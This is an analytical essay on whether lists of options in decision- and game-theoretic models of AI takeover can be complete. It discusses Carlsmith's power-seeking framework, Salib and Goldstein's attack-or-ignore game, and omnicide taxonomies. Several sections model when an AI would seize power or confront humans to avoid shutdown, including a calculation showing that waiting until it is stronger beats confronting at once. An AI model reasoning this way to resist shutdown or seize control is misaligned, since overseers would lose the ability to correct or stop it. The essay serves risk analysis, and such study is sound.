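# Can a List of Responses to AI Takeover Be Complete?

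## What a list of options is and what would make it complete

AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against the will of humans, suddenly or gradually. There are no past cases to study, so people who want to give advice about it reason from models. Some models use decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, and others use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Both kinds of analysis start from a list of what humanity could do, what an AI could do, or how a catastrophe or a rescue could come about. The analyst compares the entries and recommends or predicts one of them. An option missing from the list cannot be chosen, so the conclusion may be wrong if the list omits something important.

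### Resist, submit or bargain

Suppose AI systems have begun to seize power stations, data centres and banks, and an analyst lists two options for humans, to resist or to submit. An option is something a decision-maker could choose to do (decision theorists also say "act"). An option and a state together determine an outcome. A state is a way the world might be that the decision-maker does not control, which here is whether humans would win a fight. The analyst gives each state a probability and each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is.

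In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein gives an example in which two sides fight over resources of size 1. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and war destroys 20% of the resources. Let utility be the amount humans end up with, and suppose the AI systems would leave humans a tenth of the resources if humans submitted (the tenth is an invented figure).

| | Humans would win (probability 0.5) | AI systems would win (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
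|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Submit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of its state. For resisting, that is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which here is resisting. Resisting remains the best option as long as the humans' chance of winning is above one in eight.

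The columns of such a table, which list the states, must meet a stricter standard than the rows, which list the options. The textbook chapter *Decision Problems* and Thoma's *Decision Theory* both require the states to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility. The options only have to be open to the agent. The difference makes sense because if a state is missing, the probabilities cover only part of what could happen, and any row may come out wrong. If an option is missing, the remaining rows are still correct, but the calculation returns the best option on the list and gives no sign that a better one exists.

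Suppose a reader of the analysis proposes bargaining, which means offering the AI systems half of everything in return for peace. This leads to an outcome that appears in no cell of the table, an even division with nothing destroyed. Bargaining is not a mixture of resisting and submitting in the game-theoretic sense, which means choosing between them at random with fixed probabilities. Resisting with probability *q* and submitting otherwise is worth 0.4*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which never exceeds 0.4, whereas an even split is worth 0.5.

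The even split is one of many divisions that both sides would prefer to war. War is worth 0.4 to the AI side as well, so any division that leaves humans between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. If the humans' chance of winning drops to 30%, the range shifts to between 0.24 and 0.44. No division satisfies both sides if they disagree enough about who would win, which happens when each puts its own chance above 62.5%. Goldstein calls this an information failure and thinks it is especially likely between humans and AIs because AI capabilities are so hard to measure.

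Whether the list has a gap depends on what the analyst meant by "submit", which is unclear from the label alone. If it just means "do not resist", then striking a deal is one way of submitting, surrender is the deal with the worst terms, and the reader has found nothing new. That reading is reasonable, but the 0.1 in the table is the value of surrender, and no single number fits a row that runs from surrender to an even split.

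### When the AI side chooses too

Humans can offer half, but they cannot strike a deal alone. The AI systems may accept, refuse, or accept and later break their word. *Decision Problems* explains that Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave decision theory its standard table, required the states in the table to be independent of the option chosen. An analyst who entered the three AI responses as more states would break this requirement if the AI systems watch what humans do and react to it.

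Game theory treats the other side as a second player. Each player has a set of strategies, and every combination of strategies gives each player a utility, called a payoff. A strategy is a full plan for what the player does in every situation that could arise. "Offer half; if they refuse, fight; if they accept and then cheat, cut the power" is one strategy, though it contains several actions. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

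Goldstein illustrates both ideas with a small game. War has broken out, and each side chooses between total and limited war. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AI systems: total war | AI systems: limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Humans: limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If humans expect total war, their best response is total war, which gives them 0.1 instead of 0. If they expect limited war, their best response is limited war, which gives them 0.4 instead of 0.3. The same holds for the AI side, so the game has two equilibria. Both players prefer limited war, but either will choose total war if it expects the other to.

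Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that, under present law, humans and AIs are probably in a prisoner's dilemma over whether to attack at all. Attacking is each side's dominant strategy, the best response to anything the other side does, yet both end up worse off than they would in peace. Terms like "dominant" and "equilibrium" apply only to the strategies the modeller has listed, so a player who gains nothing by switching between two listed strategies might still gain by switching to a third that the modeller left out.

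### Events, AI actions and human actions

Writers on takeover make lists of quite different things, and it is easy to run them together. Some lists contain events, the ways in which a catastrophe or a rescue could happen. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one as a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use for nuclear power plants among other things. The disaster stands at the top, and below it the tree branches into the combinations of events that would produce it. In this tree the disaster is a superintelligent AI that seizes control and causes a global catastrophe, and it requires six conditions:

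- AI systems can reach superintelligence by improving themselves.
- Humans build an AI that is able to start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

All six conditions must hold, so the tree is also a list of six ways to survive, each of which is the failure of one condition. In several places further down, Barrett and Baum add an "anything else" entry, such as other designs for the first AI or other causes of failure, so that each branch covers every case that belongs to it.

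A complete list of this sort does not tell humans what they could do, as Barrett and Baum's paper shows. The paper presents five interventions alongside the tree: boards that review risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of AIs, and the use of AIs to police other AIs. It describes these as "some (but not all)" of the possibilities. The five interventions do not match the six rescues. Nobody can choose to make superintelligence physically impossible, and an AI that makes its own goals safe does so without human help. Deterrence would be a rescue, but none of the five interventions is a plan for deterrence. A single intervention can also affect many parts of the tree. Support for safety research bears on 30 points at the bottom (three approaches to safe goals, times five ways for each to fail, times two periods in which the failure could occur),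 and it may help a lot at one point and hardly at all at another. Enhancing humans could lower some risks and raise others, for instance if enhanced humans go on to build an unsafe AI.

An "anything else" entry completes a list of events, because an analyst can put a probability on "some other cause of failure" without knowing what the cause would be. In a list of things to do, such an entry only shows that an idea is missing, because a government cannot carry out "some other intervention".

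Lists can also cover what an AI could do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces an AI's choice to its best "rogue" option and its best non-rogue option, where going rogue means seeking power in problematic ways that its designers did not intend. Every option is either rogue or not, so the two categories cover them all. He then splits the rogue option into what the AI would have to do along the way, what it would gain from success, and what would follow from failure. His earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, instead paired the AI's favourite plan for taking over the world with the "best benign alternative". Copying itself to an outside server and stopping there fits neither description well. For such cases, the essay lets the reader substitute a lesser form of power-seeking for takeover.

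Carlsmith also restricts the comparison to options that the AI considers, and notes that developers might one day be able to filter out rogue plans before an AI weighs them. Leaving options off the AI's list could then be a safety measure, but leaving them off an analyst's list of what the AI might do is dangerous, because the AI may well consider something the analyst did not. Neither list includes what humans could do, although human choices help decide what goes on both. Tighter security, for example, removes some of the AI's options and makes others less likely to succeed.

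### Three senses of "complete"

A list is logically exhaustive if its definitions leave no case out. "Resist" and "do not resist" are exhaustive whatever the facts are. They also form a partition, meaning that every case falls into exactly one category, but the categories in an exhaustive list can overlap. For example, if every response involves force, persuasion or doing nothing, then "use force" and "use persuasion or do nothing" cover every response, even though someone could use force and persuasion at once.

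A list is exhaustive within a model if it contains everything the model allows the players to do. Salib and Goldstein treat "humans" and "AIs" as two players, each with a single list of actions, and they call this a simplification. These lists are exhaustive within the model because the modeller decides what the players can do. Whether actual governments and AI systems could do something else is a question about how well the model fits the world.

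A list is adequate for the decision if no omitted option would change the advice. Thoma reports a similar condition from the decision theorist James Joyce. People always work with a simplified version of their problem, which Savage called a small world, and Joyce thinks this is rational to the extent that they have good reason to believe the full version would give the same answer. Thoma adds that this may be too strict. Someone short of time might reasonably use a simple table even when fairly sure that the full one would give a different answer, if the simple answer is close enough and saves a lot of deliberation. *Decision Problems* has a similar test for which features of a situation belong in the table: a feature matters if the choice is sensitive to the values one might reasonably give it. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, the chance of rain matters but the chance of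 a dust storm on Mars does not. By the same test, an omitted option matters if some reasonable estimate of its value would make it the best option.

In the takeover example, the two-item list can be exhaustive without being adequate. It is logically exhaustive if "submit" means "do not resist", and it is exhaustive within any model that gives humans exactly two moves. Whether it is adequate depends on the AI systems, so the analyst cannot judge that from the words "resist" and "submit" alone. If the AI systems would accept an even split but might break it later, leaving humans with nothing, the deal is worth 0.5 times the probability that they keep it. It beats resisting, which is worth 0.4, only if that probability is above 0.8. Below that, the analyst who never thought of bargaining still gave the right advice. Goldstein has a reason to expect a low probability, which is that the AI side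 would probably grow stronger after the deal and could then demand new terms.

### Why lists name types of strategy

"Resist" names a type, a large set of strategies with something in common, rather than a single strategy in the game theorist's sense. Practical lists consist almost entirely of such names. Someone who has two actions available at each of ten successive decision points has 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible sequences of actions. The number of strategies is far larger, because a strategy must also cover what the other side might do in between. If the AI side makes one of two visible replies after each human move, the tenth decision can arise in 512 different situations, and the ten decisions together in 1,023. Choosing one of two actions for each situation gives 2 to the power of 1,023 possible plans, a number with 308 digits.

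Nobody can write that list, so analysts group the strategies and compare the groups. But a group has no payoff of its own. Barrett and Baum's "review boards", for example, could stop projects, move funds towards safer ones or set rules for publication, and they could act within one country or under a treaty. These versions would not all work equally well. Carlsmith judges each type by its best member, which is reasonable when the chooser would pick the best. The analyst then has to find that member, or at least estimate its value. A list can therefore cover every type and still mislead if the analyst judged one type by a poor member, as when "do not resist" is given the value of surrender.

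### Four positions

Writers who defend or attack such lists take one of four positions on whether anyone can justify calling them complete.

- A list is complete if the analyst divides up the possibilities so that, by logic alone, every case falls under some entry.
- A list is complete relative to a model that states who the players are and what each of them can do, and the analyst should claim no more than that.
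- No list is ever complete, because whoever draws it up may be unaware of an option, in the sense of never having thought of it, as opposed to thinking it improbable.
- A list does not have to be complete, as long as it contains the main options and serves the purpose for which the analyst made it.

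## Lists justified by logical division

The most ambitious defence of a list is that an analyst can prove it complete without knowing much about AI. The analyst divides the cases with a yes-or-no question, then divides each resulting group with another. For example, a takeover is either violent or not, and if it is violent, either some government takes part in the violence or none does. Each division covers every case because the "no" group includes whatever the "yes" group leaves out. However many questions the analyst asks, the final categories together include every case the analyst started with.

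Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, used this method to sort the harms AI could do to whole societies. Their decision tree has five yes-or-no questions, taken in order: whether a unified group created the technology, whether the creators expected a major impact, whether they foresaw a substantial risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they acted for a state. A "no" to any question ends the sequence and assigns the harm to that question's type, which gives five types. A sixth covers cases where every answer is "yes".

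The best argument for dividing cases logically is that it turns up ones people forget. Critch and Russell point to an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, who sorted AI risks by whether they arise on purpose, by mistake or from a system's environment. Yampolskiy assumed that a system's creators share one intention, so his taxonomy had no place for harm from many systems that different people built for different ends. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms from various companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, and no one in particular was responsible. An analyst who starts by asking whether the creators form a unified group has to consider cases like this one.

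Critch and Russell also admit that a complete list can be worthless. For example, sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm but help no one.

A division into two categories is guaranteed to cover every case only if one category is the negation of the other, and many pairs of opposites are not negations. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) varies each class of crisis scenario along three axes with two poles each, which allows eight combinations. One axis for loss of control is whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly make themselves or their successors more capable, has taken place. Every scenario falls on one side of that axis. Another axis is whether access to a capability is concentrated or diffuse, and a capability shared by eight companies is hard to place on it. Defining "diffuse"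 as "not concentrated" restores the guarantee, but the category then includes both capabilities shared by eight companies and capabilities available to eight billion people.

### A tree of ways for AI to kill everyone

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to omnicide, an event that kills all or almost all humans. Their tree first asks whether an intent to kill lay behind the event. If so, it asks who held the intent: states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. With unintentional omnicide, that makes five categories, and Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each with a story:

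- **No intent:** robots come to dominate the economy and the electorate, farmland gives way to solar panels, and most people starve.
- **States:** automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a larger one until the whole world is at war.
- **Institutions:** a robotics company in conflict with its government releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff.
- **Individuals:** terrorists rehearse the killing of humanity in simulated worlds until the plan works.
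- **AI:** AI systems that have already taken over use the remaining humans as raw material.

Critch and Tsimerman claim that any omnicide caused by AI falls into at least one of these categories. Some fall into several, for instance if a state and an AI both intend to kill. To make the categories mutually exclusive, they file each case under the first category in the tree that fits it. This rule doesn't make the list more complete. Because AI comes last in the tree, its category contains only cases in which no human intended to kill. Counting those cases would therefore underestimate how often AI intent plays a part.

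They also call it a tautology that human survival requires preventing all five. That would be true of any list of fatal events, complete or not. If the list were complete, preventing these five would also be enough to rule out omnicide by AI. This stronger claim depends on whether the two cuts are sound.

The first division is a true negation, because either an intent to kill lay behind the event or none did. Critch and Tsimerman follow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which an intent to kill some people makes the whole event intentional if almost everyone dies as a result, but their own stories show that it is hard to decide what counts. In the unintentional story, machines kill violent protesters "as pests", which looks like intent, although most people die of hunger. In the AI story, humans who accept AI rule fight a world war against those who reject it, and a large part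 of humanity dies in battle before the AI systems kill the rest. Human intent contributed to the deaths in battle, so the first-match rule might move the story to an earlier box. Both stories fit in the tree, but two careful readers could classify each one differently.

The second division lists possible holders of intent, and it is complete only if nothing outside the list can hold intent. An analyst can turn it into a series of yes-or-no questions, asking whether a state held the intent, if not, whether another institution did, and if not, whether any other humans did. If every answer is no, then no human or human organisation held the intent. Labelling this last category "AI" assumes that only AI could belong there, which is very plausible but is a claim about the world that logic alone can't establish.

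Intent is harder to classify when no single party holds it. Suppose people and AI systems put together a lethal plan, but each knows only part of it and none means to kill anyone. The event could count as unintentional, or as intended by a group that fits none of the four labels. Critch and Russell describe their first type, harm from technology with no unified creator, as a hedge in case the other five are not exhaustive. The intentional branch of the 2025 tree has no such hedge.

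The tree's biggest omissions come from limits on its scope set before the first question. Critch and Tsimerman set aside extinction through infertility or falling births because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. For a study of takeover, the more important limit is that the tree covers only killing. Partway through the AI story, the AI systems have won the war, and the survivors lead pleasant lives under their control. If the story stopped there, it would describe a takeover that the tree does not cover.

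In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider a wider range of outcomes. They treat permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, and point out that humanity could reach it by gradually delegating authority, without any disaster. Adding more questions about intent to the omnicide tree would not make it cover this case, because dividing a category does not add cases to it.

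### Takeover or the best alternative

An analyst can divide options in the same way as events. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith compares an AI's favourite takeover plan with its best alternative. The comparison relies on such a division, since any plan either aims at takeover or doesn't.

The comparison depends on five factors, which fit into one inequality. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the chance that its favourite takeover plan succeeds. Let *S* be the value it places on success, less whatever it dislikes having to do along the way, and let *F* be the value it places on a failed attempt. Let *B* be the value of its best alternative. The AI attempts takeover if

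*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* = 0.5, *S* = 100 and *F* = 0, so attempting takeover is worth 50 to the AI. If the best alternative the analyst can think of is to keep working quietly, worth 20, the analyst will predict an attempted takeover. That prediction is wrong if the AI could also strike a deal worth 60, even though the two categories were exhaustive. *B* is the value of the best plan that does not aim at takeover, and nobody has a list of all those plans. Overlooking one can make *B* look too low but never too high. Similarly, the value of attempting takeover depends on the best takeover plan, and an AI may find a better one than the analyst did. The two errors push the forecast in opposite directions, so an analyst who knows that both lists have gaps still does not know whether the forecast overstates or understates the risk of takeover.

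It should not matter that nobody has listed the alternatives if takeover is so easy that the AI could have everything the best alternative offers and something more. Takeover would then be better for the AI than any alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Carlsmith considers this assumption of very easy takeover central to the classic argument for AI risk, and he stresses how much power it attributes to the AI. His example is an AI that wants to make a single paperclip and takes over the world just to ensure that the paperclip exists. If the attempt had even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, the plan would look much less attractive. When takeover is difficult or risky, the analyst needs to estimate *B*.

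Forum readers have objected that writers on takeover overlook the alternatives. The post *Can the AI afford to wait?* describes an AI in training whose goals differ from those of its developers. The AI can try to seize power now, when it may be too weak, or wait and risk that further training changes its goals or that the developers abandon the model. A commenter replied that the AI has other options, especially if it is weaker than the rest of the world combined. It could trade, persuade people to grant it legal rights, or argue publicly for its goals, and its arguments might keep influencing people even if someone deleted it.

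A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly argues that an AI that wants paperclips could sell its labour and buy a "gargantuan number" of them, whereas war is wasteful, may fail, and gives everyone else, including other AIs, a reason to fight back. The commenter adds that the gains from takeover over compromise may shrink as takeover gets easier, so even a small drawback to takeover could make compromise the better choice. If this is right, the classic argument has to show not only that takeover would be easy but also that success would bring the AI more than a deal would.

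The objection shows that "attempt takeover or wait" is not a complete list, because an AI that opens negotiations is doing neither. The post itself mentions in passing that the AI might negotiate. The objection does not refute Carlsmith's division, since trade, legal advocacy and public argument are all plans that do not aim at takeover, but it does challenge the value people give to *B*. Another reader made much the same point in the discussion, suggesting that the objector's framework and Carlsmith's must be translatable into each other.

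The objector and a third commenter both accept that the AI either aims at takeover or does not, but this division does not settle how much the best alternative to takeover would be worth to it. The third commenter guessed that the alternative would be worth close to zero, because the AI's values would have almost nothing in common with human ones and humans could not credibly promise it a share of the future. The objector expects lawful trade to make the AI rich.

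People may disagree about which side of the division a plan belongs on. The objector was concerned with violent or unlawful takeover. A critic replied with the example of an AI that lawfully lobbies for permission to run factories whose waste heat boils the oceans. Carlsmith counts a plan as takeover-seeking if the AI chooses it partly because it expects the plan to lead to takeover. By that test, an AI that lobbies in order to gain control of the world is seeking takeover, but an AI that gets rich lawfully and ends up in control by accident is not. People threatened by the second AI might see little difference between the two cases.

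### How a fault tree inherits gaps

Critch and Russell say that safety engineers often use fault trees to make sure they have covered every possible failure. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) is more modest, saying that a tree does not model all possible failures and includes only the faults the analyst considers realistic. Both descriptions are fair, because "the pump works" and "the pump does not work" cover every case, but the causes an engineer lists under "does not work" are the ones engineers have thought of.

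Barrett and Baum's 2016 fault tree uses logic gates to join each event to the events below it. An OR gate means that any one of the lower events is enough to cause the upper one, and an AND gate means that all of them are required. The gate is purely logical, but its output is correct only if the list of lower events is complete.

Barrett and Baum include catch-all entries elsewhere, but none for takeoff, the process in which the first self-improving system becomes superintelligent. They classify takeoff as either "hard" (fast, with no opportunity for humans to intervene) or "soft" (slow, with significant opportunity), and list more hardware, better hardware and better software as the possible causes of each. A takeoff that leaves humans a brief and doubtful opportunity to intervene fits neither description, and no entry covers a takeoff with some other cause.

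Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the six routes has a 5% chance of getting past the limits that people set, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Adding an overlooked seventh route with a 20% chance raises the total to 41%. Every AND gate higher up multiplies this total by other probabilities, so an estimate that omits the seventh route understates the chance of the whole catastrophe by the same proportion.

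A gap under an AND gate makes the tree overstate the risk instead. If catastrophe required a seventh condition besides the six in Barrett and Baum's tree, and that condition had an independent 50% chance of holding, the true probability would be half of what the tree gives. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report from a workshop of 22 experts that many current risk models may be lower bounds because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. This is true of missing scenarios, which belong under an OR gate, but a model that also leaves out obstacles to catastrophe could err in either direction.

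Even with a complete list of inputs, an analyst can say little about the risk without knowing which gate joins them. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI beforehand, including a catch-all, and join their failures with a gate marked "AND/OR?". If any one measure is enough for safety, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, which has about a 6% chance of happening if each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing. If safety requires all four, one failure makes the AI unsafe, and under the same assumption the chance rises to about 94%.

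The tree is also limited to superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, so it excludes a takeover by AI systems that human engineers improved step by step. Barrett and Baum assume for the purposes of the model, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not in itself a catastrophe. No catch-all lower in the tree covers what these two choices exclude.

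### What the guarantee costs

A long enough chain of yes-or-no questions can describe most of a subject in useful detail and still be exhaustive. Each question names one feature, and the last category holds everything that has none of those features. Suppose an analyst asks of an AI that is not aiming at takeover whether it trades, then whether it argues for legal rights, then whether it waits. The first three categories suggest human responses, such as offering terms, passing laws or inspecting the system. The fourth holds every plan that does none of these three things, so no particular response follows from it. The list needs this category to be exhaustive, and any plan that nobody has thought of is likely to be in it.

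The analyst can keep the last category small by making the others broad, but this makes them less informative too. Critch and Tsimerman put every unintentional omnicide into one category, while Critch and Russell divide harm that a unified group of creators did not intend into three types. They have a separate type for technology with no unified creator. An AI that escapes from a laboratory is "bigger than expected", a popular product that creates problems and solves them only for its own users is "worse than expected", and a company that accepts widespread harm as a side effect of profit shows "willful indifference". Tighter laboratory security would help with the first but not the third. For harm that no one in particular is accountable for, Critch and Russell recommend regulatory foresight and coordination, and compare the task to that of the US Food and Drug Administration. Someone told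 only to prevent unintentional omnicide would not know which of these measures to take. Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge that their categories call for different preventive measures, but leave others to work these out.

"Do not resist" is also too vague to guide a government, which would still have to decide what to offer. To make the category specific enough to act on, the analyst has to say which bargains are possible and how the AI systems would respond. That requires assumptions about the players that cannot be derived from logic alone.

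## Lists justified by a stated model

An analyst who builds a model states its assumptions and claims only that the list is complete within the model. This limited claim is easier to defend if analysts can never work on the real problem, only on a simplified one, as Savage argued in his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*.

### Small worlds

Savage started from the proverb "look before you leap". Someone who followed it literally would make only one decision in their life, by surveying every way the world might turn out and every plan for living in it, then picking the best plan. He thought this was absurd as practical advice, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead isolate a small part of the problem, a small world, and work on that. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth egg that may be rotten. There are two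 states (the egg is good or rotten) and three options: break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

Each state in a small world combines many more detailed states, so each outcome is a gamble over what happens next. In the takeover table, humans who resist and win get 0.8, which is an average over quick victories and ruinous ones. The small table will rank its options as the fuller one would if every figure in it is the right average for its column. Savage's theory also requires each outcome to have the same utility in every state. Suppose an even split is worth 0.5 to humans if they would win a war, because AI systems that expect to lose have a reason to keep the bargain, but only 0.2 if the AI systems would win. At even odds the average is 0.35. That figure is right for humans who offer the split in either case, but too low for a plan that leads to a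 split only when humans would win, because the split is then worth 0.5.

Lumping states together can also remove options. Savage defined an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state, so a table with fewer states can represent fewer acts. Suppose the AI systems would keep an even split with probability 0.6 and would otherwise take everything, regardless of who would win a war. Offering the split is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 from resisting. If humans could find out beforehand whether the AI systems would keep their word, they could offer the split to trustworthy systems and resist the others. That plan is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46. Like the cook's saucer, it lets people check before they commit, but a table that doesn't distinguish AI systems that keep deals from those that break them can't include it.

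Savage looked for a usable test of whether a small world gives the same answer as the fuller problem, but did not find one. He described cases in which someone's preferences obey every axiom of his theory within the small world but imply different probabilities from those in the fuller problem, so consistency within the small world is not enough. The only sure check is to compare the two, and anyone who could work out the fuller problem would not need the small world. Savage doubted that these mismatches would often mislead anyone, but he saw the lack of a usable test as a reason for caution.

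### Options a modeller can safely drop

Game theorists have exact rules for shortening a list of strategies, but the rules apply only inside a model. One rule covers duplicates. Two strategies are duplicates if switching from one to the other never changes any player's payoff, whatever the other players do. For example, one plan might be "cut the power now, and offer a truce if the power is still on tomorrow" and another "cut the power now, and attack if the power is still on tomorrow". If cutting the power always works, the two plans always lead to the same result, so a modeller can drop either one.

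Another rule lets the modeller drop any strictly dominated strategy, which is one that gives the player a lower payoff than some other strategy whatever the other players do. No rational player would use it and no equilibrium contains it, so dropping it leaves every equilibrium in place. The better alternative can also be a random mixture of strategies. In the table where resisting yields 0.8 if humans would win and 0 otherwise, and submitting yields 0.1 either way, a third option of token resistance might yield 0.4 if humans would win and 0.04 otherwise. Neither resisting nor submitting is better than token resistance in both columns, but tossing a coin between them yields 0.45 and 0.05 on average, so the modeller can drop token resistance. A strategy that never does better than another but sometimes does equally well needs more care, since dropping it can eliminate an equilibrium.

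These rules don't help with options nobody has thought of, because applying them to a strategy requires knowing its payoffs. Dominance also depends on what the other players can do. A strategy that is dominated against the opponent's listed moves may be the best reply to an unlisted one. A modeller who drops strategies on one side is therefore relying on the other side's list being complete.

### Attack or ignore

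In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a game in which humans and AIs each have two moves. They call the setting a "state of nature" because, under present law, an AI has no rights or duties and its owner may delete it at will. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AIs: attack | AIs: ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans: ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

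These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking earns each side 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other does not, so the only equilibrium is mutual attack. Mutual attack has the lowest combined payoff of the four outcomes, 2,000 compared with 6,000 for peace.

Salib and Goldstein define the two moves, attacking and ignoring, broadly. A human attack is anything that keeps an AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is any strategy that might stop humans from pursuing theirs. Ignoring the other side means not attempting an attack, so the two moves cover everything a player could do.

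The payoffs, however, are for an all-out attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that limited attacks would be unwise for either side. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from a much larger group of humans, and humans who disabled an AI only temporarily should expect it to strike back. Each side therefore has a reason to disempower the other permanently. They acknowledge that one could doubt whether either side could credibly threaten a devastating counterattack. If that doubt is justified, a limited attack is a separate option with its own payoff, even though the word "attack" already covers it.

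"Ignore" has the same problem. By this definition, humans who protect their networks and build backup power stations, but attack no one, are ignoring the AIs. If the AIs then attack, a payoff of 0 for these humans looks too low. Trade would also count as ignoring, but Salib and Goldstein leave it out because they derive the available moves from existing technology and institutions, and an AI cannot make an enforceable contract under present law. They propose changing the law to allow such contracts, which would put trade on the list.

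The exact payoffs do not matter as long as their order stays the same. Attacking is dominant if a lone attack has a higher payoff than peace and fighting back has a higher payoff than being defenceless. If a lone attack were worth only 2,900, peace would be a second equilibrium. If mutual attack were worth less than 0, each side would want to attack only if the other did not, as in the game of chicken. Salib and Goldstein mention both games as alternatives. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it applies to many conflicts and partly because it is the hardest of these situations to escape.

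Some of their further results are much more sensitive to the payoffs. They consider laws that protect AIs against deletion and other extreme treatment but let humans exploit them. Under these laws, humans choose between exploiting and ignoring AIs, and AIs choose between attacking and obeying. With the original payoffs, such laws can bring peace if 1,500 is transferred from humans to AIs. Obedient AIs then get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by attacking, and humans get 3,500 from exploiting them, more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring them. If a lone attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works, even though the available moves are the same. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, but giving them that much leaves humans with less than 3,000.

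### Comply or confront

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies a single AI that can comply with humans or confront them. The AI earns a reward *r* in each time step while it runs. If it complies, humans shut it down with probability *p* per step. If it confronts them, it loses a one-off amount *C* but always succeeds, so it can never be shut down. A reward one step away counts for *γ* (gamma) times as much as the same reward now, where *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

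A compliant AI is still running after one step with probability 1 − *p*, after two steps with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. Its expected reward is

*r* + *γ*(1 − *p*)*r* + *γ*²(1 − *p*)²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

An AI that confronts at once pays *C*, earns nothing in that step, and then collects *r* in every later step, for a total of *γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*. Confronting is therefore worthwhile if

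*C* < *γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the right-hand side is 99*r* − 50.25*r* = 48.75*r*. A patient AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a risk of 1% per step. (If it also earned its reward during the confrontation, the threshold would be 49.75*r*.)

The AI could also comply for a while and confront later, which gives it infinitely many plans. Saklakov considers only "now" and "never", which is legitimate in this model. The value of complying for *n* steps and then confronting is a weighted average of the values of "now" and "never", with weight (*γ*(1 − *p*))ⁿ on "now". An average cannot exceed the larger of the two values, so no delayed confrontation is worth more than the better of "now" and "never".

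That argument fails if the AI grows stronger over time, as Saklakov points out in a footnote. Suppose confrontation would subtract 60*r* from the AI's payoff today but only 20*r* in ten steps. Confronting now is worth 39*r* and never confronting is worth 50.25*r*, so an analyst who considers only these two plans will predict peace. But waiting ten steps and then confronting is worth about 73.8*r*. Peace would last ten steps at most, and the analyst would have no warning before it ended.

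An extra option can also make confrontation less attractive. Suppose the AI can cut the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.2% per step without giving up any reward, perhaps by letting humans inspect it more closely or by making itself harder to replace. Complying in this way is worth *r* / (1 − 0.99 × 0.998), or about 83.5*r*, so confrontation is worthwhile only if its cost is less than about 15.5*r*. If the cost is between 15.5*r* and 48.75*r*, the AI would confront humans if it had only the original two options, but not if it also had this one. If this option cut the risk below about 0.01% per step, the AI would not confront humans even if it lost only one step's reward by doing so.

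The assumption that confrontation always succeeds matters just as much. If a failed attempt leads to shutdown, the expected return from confrontation is 99*r* multiplied by the chance of success. An AI with less than about a 51% chance would then prefer to comply even if confrontation had no other drawback.

Saklakov later makes humans a second player, who can either trust the AI or shut it down first. He concludes that no peaceful equilibrium exists unless the AI would lose by confronting humans. The list of human options also omits an obvious one, making shutdown less likely. In some cases, a credible promise to use the off-switch less would remove the AI's reason to fight. Saklakov keeps the shutdown probability fixed when calculating the AI's gain, although his discussion of several competing groups suggests that jointly monitored off-switches could help humans keep that probability low.

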